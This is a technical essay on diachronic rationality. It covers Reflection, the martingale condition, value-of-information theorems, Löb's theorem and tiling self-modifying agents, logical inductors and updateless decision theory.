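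David Lewis accepted Jeffrey's rule as advice for fallible people, but he intended conditionalization for "a severely idealized, superhuman subject" who never mistakes the evidence. Huttegger argues in *Superconditioning* that the two rules are closer than this suggests, because someone who uses Jeffrey's rule may have an ideal counterpart who conditionalizes. We construct the counterpart by labeling each possibility with the dealer's later credence. The labels "0.8" and "0.2" each get probability 1/2. Mahogany gets 0.8 of the first label's probability and 0.2 of the second's, which is 0.4 and 0.1 overall. Conditionalizing on a label then produces the right later credence, and the total for mahogany is 0.5, which matches her current credence. If her possible later credences were 0.8 and 0.6, no choice of probabilities for the labels would give 0.5, and nothing she could learn would account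 for the change.

### Changing one's mind without a rule

Jeffrey did not regard his own rule as compulsory either, and he called his broader position radical probabilism. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, quotes Jeffrey's remark that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots", and describes conditionalization as one legitimate form of learning among many. A mathematician who spends a day thinking about a conjecture may revise any of her credences, including the conditional ones, without being able to say beforehand how. Skyrms calls this black-box learning.

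She has no rule for Lewis's bookie to exploit. But she may still have expectations about her later credence, and a bookie can exploit those. Suppose that her credence in the conjecture is 0.6 this morning, while her expected credence this evening is 0.5. The bookie makes two trades with her now:

- He sells her a truth ticket for 60 cents. It pays $1 if the conjecture is true.
- He buys a credence ticket from her for 50 cents. This evening she must pay him her credence in the conjecture, in dollars.

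If her credence this evening is 0.3, she owes him 30 cents on the credence ticket. He then offers her 30 cents for the truth ticket, which she considers fair. If her credence is 0.9, both sums are 90 cents. The evening payments always cancel, so she loses 10 cents, and nobody has to find out whether the conjecture is true. If she expected her credence to rise, the bookie would take the other side of each trade. Only someone who meets the martingale condition is safe. The scheme assumes that both parties can read her later credence correctly, so Rescorla's objection to the horse race applies here too.

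Goldstein's 1983 argument covers estimates of any quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, as well as credences. In the passage that opens Huttegger's *Reflection* (2017), Goldstein grants that he may be unable to say how or why his beliefs will change, but maintains that coherence still guides what he should now believe about the changes. In 2006 Skyrms proved that a coherent radical probabilist must satisfy Reflection as well as the martingale condition. So Reflection still applies even when no rule for updating does. The mathematician may end the day with almost any credence in her conjecture, but her present credence must take account of the credences she thinks she may end up with.

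### Whether credences settle down

A step-by-step form of the martingale condition requires that, whatever course a person's credences take up to a given day, their expected credence for the next day equals their credence on the given day. Anyone who satisfies this condition must be certain that their credence in each claim will converge. Sandy Zabell applied the mathematics of martingales to radical probabilism in a 2002 paper.

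To see why, suppose a trader buys a ticket from the mathematician that pays $1 if a claim is true. He buys whenever her credence in the claim is 0.4 or lower, and sells the ticket back when her credence reaches 0.6. Each round trip earns him at least 20 cents. At worst, he is left holding one ticket, for which he paid at most 40 cents. She considers every trade fair, so she expects his profit to be zero. She therefore can't expect more than two round trips on average, however long he trades, and must give an endless series of them a probability of zero. The same reasoning works for any other pair of prices.

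The step-by-step form is essential. If the man with the noisy swings jumps at random between 0.2 and 0.8 every day, he can correctly expect an average credence of 0.5 on each future day, but his credence will never settle. He fails the stronger condition because, on a day when his credence is 0.8, his expected credence for the next day is 0.5, not 0.8.

A person who is certain that her credences will settle may be wrong. Suppose a woman is sure a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. She conditionalizes on each toss, so every head doubles the odds on the two-thirds hypothesis and every tail halves them. In fact the coin is fair. With probability 1, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time her credence in the two-thirds hypothesis will return to 1/2. The next toss will then move it to 1/3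 or 2/3, so it will never settle.

She has done nothing incoherent. When her credence in the two-thirds hypothesis is 2/3, she thinks the probability of heads is 5/9. Heads would raise her credence to 0.8 and tails would lower it to 0.5, so she expects it to average 2/3 after the toss. Someone who knew that the coin was fair would expect it to average 0.65. A trader could buy tickets on the two-thirds hypothesis from her at 1/3 and sell them back at 2/3 forever. But this is not a Dutch strategy, because she is certain that the coin is biased, and if it were biased, the trader might be left with a losing ticket.

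She could avoid the trouble by allowing for a fair coin or one with any fixed bias. But she would still have trouble with a sequence of 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads and so on, because the proportion of heads would keep swinging between about one sixth and five sixths. Coherent people must expect their opinions to converge, but whether they will converge depends on whether the possibilities they took seriously included something close enough to the truth.

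### A defence without a bookmaker

Some defences of Reflection don't depend on bets against a bookie. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* gives one based on accuracy. A credence of 0.8 has an error of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, and these errors are then squared. Suppose the dealer thinks that, if her later credence in mahogany is 0.8, the chair is only 50 percent likely to be mahogany. Her expected squared error at 0.8 is (0.5 × 0.04) + (0.5 × 0.64), or 0.34. She could reduce it to 0.25 by planning to adopt a credence of 0.5 whenever she would otherwise arrive at 0.8. An improvement of this kind is available unless she satisfies Reflection.

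The result also holds for many measures of error besides squared error, roughly those by which a person always expects their own present credence to do better than any other fixed number. It assumes that the person can already describe the later credences they might have. Huttegger treats accuracy as a requirement that other considerations may outweigh. The comparison uses the dealer's present credences throughout, so the argument concerns what she should plan and can't show that following the plan will bring her closer to the truth.

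The other defence starts from the value of free information. Suppose a seller offers the dealer the chair at a price that would earn her $100 if it is mahogany and lose her $200 if it isn't. At her present credence of 0.5, she would expect to lose $50 by buying, so she would decline. If she looks first and ends up at 0.8, she will expect to gain $40 and will buy. At 0.2 she will decline. The two results are equally likely, so looking first is worth half of $40, or $20. But this calculation assumes Reflection. If she regarded the later credence as noise, she would expect to lose $50 whenever it led her to buy, and would prefer not to look.

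The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility for someone who conditionalizes. Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, and that conditionalization is not needed. With finitely many acts and states of the world, the theorem holds for anyone who satisfies Reflection for their whole set of later credences and expects to choose the best act by those credences, however those credences come about. It therefore applies whether people change their credences after a day's thinking or after a glance at something.

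The theorem fails when looking spoils the thing observed, as when someone lights a match to check that it is dry. It also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of choosing it would be. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the chooser to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside the closed box, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

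In *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, Huttegger (2014) reverses the argument. He proposes that a genuine learning experience cannot foreseeably lead to worse decisions than one could have made before it, and derives Reflection from this. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) studies this argument and the betting argument using the more general mathematics needed for infinite sets of possibilities.

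*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the derivation also has to assume that people will know their later credences. Suppose the dealer's credence in mahogany is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 this evening if the chair is mahogany and 0.2 if it isn't, but she won't then be sure which credence she has. Reflection fails because her current credence in mahogany, given that her evening credence will be 0.9, is 1 rather than 0.9. Even the martingale condition fails, since her expected evening credence is 0.55. Yet her evening credence will be closer to the truth whether or not the chair is mahogany, so she should want to base any decision on it.

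She needs a weaker condition, which Dorst and his co-authors call Total Trust. For any quantity X and number t, her present expectation of X must be at least t, supposing that her later expectation of X is at least t. They prove that, with finitely many possibilities, this condition holds exactly when she would prefer to make every decision using the later opinions. Dorst had earlier proposed, in *Evidence*, a version that covered only credences in claims, but a computer search found a counterexample with three possible worlds.

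The two-ticket bookie could still try to win five cents from the dealer. But Dorst and colleagues prove that bets cannot guarantee a loss if their terms are the same in every possible world. The bookie's evening price varies with the dealer's credence, and Dorst and colleagues doubt that losses on such bets show irrationality. The price would also give the dealer new information, since she could infer from an offer at 90 cents that the chair is mahogany.

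They also find that Reflection is too strong a requirement when the decisions concern a single question, even for people who will know their own credences. The dealer may expect to be underconfident, thinking the chair 90 percent likely to be mahogany if her later credence is 0.8, and 10 percent likely if it is 0.2. She violates Reflection, but by her current credences the free look at the chair is worth $35. For any bet on the wood alone, she would do at least as well by waiting. The value of information therefore supports the full principle only for someone who wants to rely on their later opinions about everything, including what those opinions are.

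### Reasonable changes and their source

One objection to radical probabilism is that it permits any change of mind. This is partly true of single changes. Persi Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that, with finitely many possibilities, any single change can be represented as conditionalization unless it gives positive credence to something that had none before. If a man goes to bed 30 percent confident of a theory and wakes up 95 percent confident, we can't tell from those two numbers whether he learned something overnight or lost his judgement.

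Jeffrey's answer was to consider only reasonable changes, which lets a radical probabilist trust the results of further thought and still refuse a drug that would alter their credences. But representing a change as learning isn't enough to make it reasonable. The labels used to represent the dealer's glance as conditionalization can also be applied to the man's noisy swings. The dealer thinks her later credence will depend on the wood, while the man thinks his is noise. Reflection expresses that judgement exactly, but people need other grounds for making it.

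Another objection is that the principle doesn't explain where updates come from. Conditionalization leaves the starting credences unexplained, but it determines every later credence from them. A radical probabilist has no such procedure. Huttegger discusses one possible source of updates, a machine that Skyrms imagined. At the level of its machine code, the machine conditionalizes on propositions that its engineer can't express, but the engineer sees only unexplained shifts in the machine's credences. This is possible only if the machine's credences before each shift are a weighted average of the ones it might move to. Human perception may work in a similar way.

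That possibility doesn't help with changes in credence that come from thinking alone. An engineer building a reasoner would still have to specify how it revises its credences as it calculates. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, provide a worked-out method.

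## Can a formal reasoner trust its own later conclusions?

An engineer could avoid the problem of revising credences by building a reasoner that acts only on what it can prove. If its axioms are true and its rules are valid, such a reasoner never reaches a false conclusion. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the reasoner cannot rely on this fact about itself.

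### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so T can express claims about what T proves. Write □A for the claim that T proves A. Löb's theorem is then:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

By Löb's theorem, T proves □A → A only for sentences A that it also proves, even though □A → A just means that A is true if T proves it.

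The argument needs a self-referential sentence S, which T proves to be equivalent to □S → A. Suppose that T proves □A → A. The following reasoning can then take place inside T:

- Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves □S → A, which is equivalent to S.
- T proves □S too, because it can verify any proof in T.
- So T proves A, and by the assumption A is true.

This establishes □S → A, which is equivalent to S, so T proves S. T therefore also proves □S, and A follows.

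If A is the equation 0 = 1, then □A → A amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T can't prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in 2013. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they model agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

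Suppose a program controls a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving in T that doing so is safe. Its engineers ask it to approve a faster replacement that follows the same rule. Before approving it, the controller must prove that every valve the replacement opens will be safe to open. The controller can easily prove that the replacement will open valve 7 only if T proves that doing so is safe. But it must also prove that if T proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening valve 7 is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that opening valve 7 is safe, and the same goes for every other valve.

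If the controller could check every valve in advance, it would hardly need a replacement. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argue in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that if an agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent therefore needs to reason about its successor's general properties rather than its particular actions, which Soares and Fallenstein call "Vingean reflection."

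Giving each successor a weaker theory partly avoids the problem. Suppose T₁ is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. But a controller that uses T can't approve a successor that can prove everything it can. Each replacement can also prove less than its predecessor, although it was meant to be an improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid running out of theories, but thought these solved only part of the problem.

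Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed, such as real computers. The theorem can also help such reasoners trust each other. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

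### Probabilities that describe themselves

Reasoners that deal in probabilities have more room. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent language with enough arithmetic can't define its own truth, because it could then express the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They proved that there is a probability function P, defined on sentences that may mention P itself, with the following property for all rational numbers a and b:

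If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For any margin, however small, the function P thus assigns probability 1 to each of its values lying within that margin of the true value, but it does not always assign probability 1 to the exact value. Always doing so would lead to a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5 and P assigned probability 1 to this, P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.5 or more and P assigned probability 1 to that, P(G) would be 0. With margins, P(G) can be exactly 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, but only probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5.

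The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that P exists without giving a way to calculate it. No computer could calculate P. It gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, so a program that computed it could go through all arithmetical sentences and pick a consistent set that settles every one. Gödel's work on incompleteness implies that no program can do this.

### A market in mathematical claims

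Christiano's function also leaves nothing to learn by thinking, since it is already certain of everything that follows from the axioms. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The probability axioms then require a person to be as confident of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if they have never calculated the digit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a standard for reasoners who haven't finished working things out. They describe it as a market:

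- A deductive process publishes more theorems each day. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- The reasoner sets a daily price for a share in each sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence.
- Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. Their computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and the size of their trades must depend continuously on the prices.

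To find out whether a trader is winning, we value its holdings in every possible world that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the deductive process publishes it on day 100. A trader who buys a share every day never risks more than $50, and gains 50 cents a day from day 100 on. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents and the process has published "A or B", a trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents in total, and the two shares together are worth at least $1. This holds even if the process never settles A or B separately.

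The criterion resembles the ban on Dutch books, but it ignores bookies who need too much computing time. It is stricter in that it also forbids unlimited gains from a limited risk. The woman who was sure that a fair coin was biased counted as coherent, even though a trader could profit forever from the swings in her credences. Under the new criterion he exploits her, since he never risks more than a third of a dollar and his gains have no limit. A logical inductor's prices therefore converge, whereas a coherent person only has to be certain that her credences will.

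Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm simulates more traders each day, gives them budgets and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the trades change continuously with the prices. If a trader bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any higher price, it might trade at every price.

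### Trusting later prices

The self-trust theorems relate the price on day n to the price on a later day, f(n). The function f must be a deferral function, meaning that f(n) is greater than n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). This lets traders tell when the later day has come. Both n + 1 and 2ⁿ qualify.

Write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for a sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, and Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call the following theorem "no expected net update":

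Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)).

The sign ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the martingale condition, but it holds only approximately and in the long run. The reason is roughly the same as in the example where the bookie used two tickets to take 10 cents from the mathematician. If the gap between today's price and the expected later price did not close, a trader could keep making money by selling shares in φₙ and buying claims on its later price, or the reverse.

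Suppose φₙ is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that the digit is too far out for anyone to compute or predict by day n. The inductor learns to price φₙ at about 10 cents. It may also learn that it will have calculated the digit by day f(n), so the price will then be close to either $0 or $1. It must then assign a probability of about 0.1 to the higher price.

The self-trust theorem comes closer to Reflection. It uses a softened threshold, a weight w that depends on the later price. For a threshold p and a small positive number δ, the weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, and 1 if it is above p + δ. In between, it rises in a straight line. Counting φₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false, the theorem is

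Eₙ(φₙ · w) ≳ p · Eₙ(w),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero. Dividing by Eₙ(w) gives, roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Even if the inductor now gives a sentence a credence of 0.1, its credence in that sentence is at least about 0.95 on the supposition that its later credence will exceed 0.95. Dividing by Eₙ(w) is unreliable if Eₙ(w) shrinks to zero, because the error may then be large relative to it.

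The theorem follows from a more general one, by which we can replace φₙ with its later price when calculating the expectation:

Eₙ(φₙ · w) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) · w).

Whenever w is above zero, the later price is above p, so the right-hand side is at least p · Eₙ(w). The general theorem also holds for other weights that vary continuously with the prices, and a weight that picks out later prices close to r gives an approximate version of van Fraassen's equation. Because the theorem covers estimates of quantities as well as credences in sentences, logical inductors also come to satisfy a softened form of Total Trust, the condition Dorst et al. proposed.

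Someone with poor judgement can satisfy Reflection, because it constrains only what they now think of their later opinions. Logical inductors also meet a standard that depends on which sentences are true. Suppose a logical inductor gives a price of about 0.8 to some of the sentences in a sequence like φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and the deductive process eventually settles all of those sentences. If the proportion of them that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 0.8.

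Logical inductors also come to trust the theory they start from, as far as Gödel's theorem allows. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, an inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain by day n that the theory cannot prove a contradiction in fewer than g(n) symbols. Its credence that the theory cannot prove a contradiction at all stays below 1, even in the limit.

### A sentence about its own future price

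For each n, let L be the sentence "The price of L on day f(n) will be below 0.5." If the price on that day is exactly 0.4, L is true, so the inductor's present credence in L given that price should be 1, but Reflection requires it to be 0.4. If the price is exactly 0.5, L is false, and the credence should be 0 rather than the 0.5 that Reflection requires.

Unlike in the cases of drugs and forgetting, the later judgement need not be faulty. Reflection fails here because the later credence determines whether the sentence is true.

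On day f(n), traders will buy L if its price is clearly below 0.5 and sell if it is clearly above. The price therefore ends up so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below. Suppose that on day n the inductor assigns probability 0.5 to each. With a sharp threshold at 0.5, w would be 1 if the later price was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. L is false whenever w is 1, so the left-hand side of the self-trust inequality would be 0. The right-hand side would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the inequality would fail however long the inductor had been running.

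If the threshold is softened with δ = 0.01 and the later price, when it is above 0.5, is 0.5001, the weight is only 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. This goes to zero as the later price approaches 0.5, so the theorem holds. With a threshold of 0.4, the weight is 1 on both sides of 0.5. The left-hand side is then 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.4, as the theorem requires.

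Supposing that the later price is near 0.4 causes no trouble either, because a weight that picks out prices around 0.4 will almost always be zero, which makes both sides of the general equation close to zero. The inductor can still recognise that a later price of exactly 0.4 would be a mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a reasoner should be able to see where a paradox will mislead its later self.

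### From beliefs to actions

All these guarantees hold only in the long run, and there is no computable limit on how long that may be. They don't ensure that the probability the inductor assigns to Goldbach's conjecture today is sensible, or that it is close to the one the inductor expects to assign tomorrow. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It can't choose which questions to work on, and it doesn't make decisions.

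Even perfect trust in its later beliefs would not make an agent tile. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if she predicts that it would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of (0.5 × $100) − (0.5 × $10), or $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that decides by its current beliefs will therefore refuse, and it knows this beforehand. It may fully satisfy Reflection and still want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

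In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything, so it pays the $10. In their terms, an agent trusts a later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he had no positive tiling result.

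Their easiest theorem concerns an agent that starts by choosing a plan that covers every situation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if only its outward behaviour affects the results. But it has to work out all its later actions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out for powerful agents.

A more realistic agent makes each choice when it comes up. It may then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will press a button twice, with no memory of the other press, and will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 90 percent sure that its other choice will be red, it expects $4.50 from pressing red and $1 from pressing green. It would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind does not strictly prefer to modify itself, given five assumptions:

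- Each self-modification changes a single other choice and causes no further modifications.
- Forcing a later choice by self-modification is worth the same as behaving identically now and making that later choice anyway.
- The agent knows what decision rule it follows, though it need not know what it will choose.
- It is certain that the later choice that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination with its present one.
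- It expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to its decision rule as by fixing the best later choice now.

To see how the proof works, suppose the plant controller can rewrite itself so that it will open valve 7 tomorrow. The fairness assumption implies that this rewrite is worth no more than leaving its code alone and opening valve 7 anyway. That is worth no more than combining its present action with the best choice for tomorrow. The last assumption implies that leaving tomorrow's choice to the decision rule is worth at least as much as that combination. The controller already expects to follow that rule, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

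The last assumption plays much of the role that Reflection played in Good's theorem on free information, since both make the agent expect its later choices to be good. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and think it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The agent also has to reason about its own expectations, which is difficult without something like Christiano's self-describing function.

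Logical inductors seem suited to supplying that self-knowledge, but Demski and colleagues describe two obstacles to using them. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary. The agent must also assign probabilities to everything it might come to believe. At any time, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is longer than any of those sentences. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that addresses this size problem. Demski and Martín Soto had constructed an updateless theory for logical inductors in 2023, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

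Other work tries to weaken the assumptions or return to proofs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent's later choices fall short of the best, provided the average shortfall goes to zero as it learns. The result still requires a condition on the inductor's beliefs and assumes that the probabilities of different branches of possibility are independent, though the independence assumption can be dropped by accepting bounded optimality. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) concerns a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program can't prove its own safety, but a small change to the set-up restores its self-trust.
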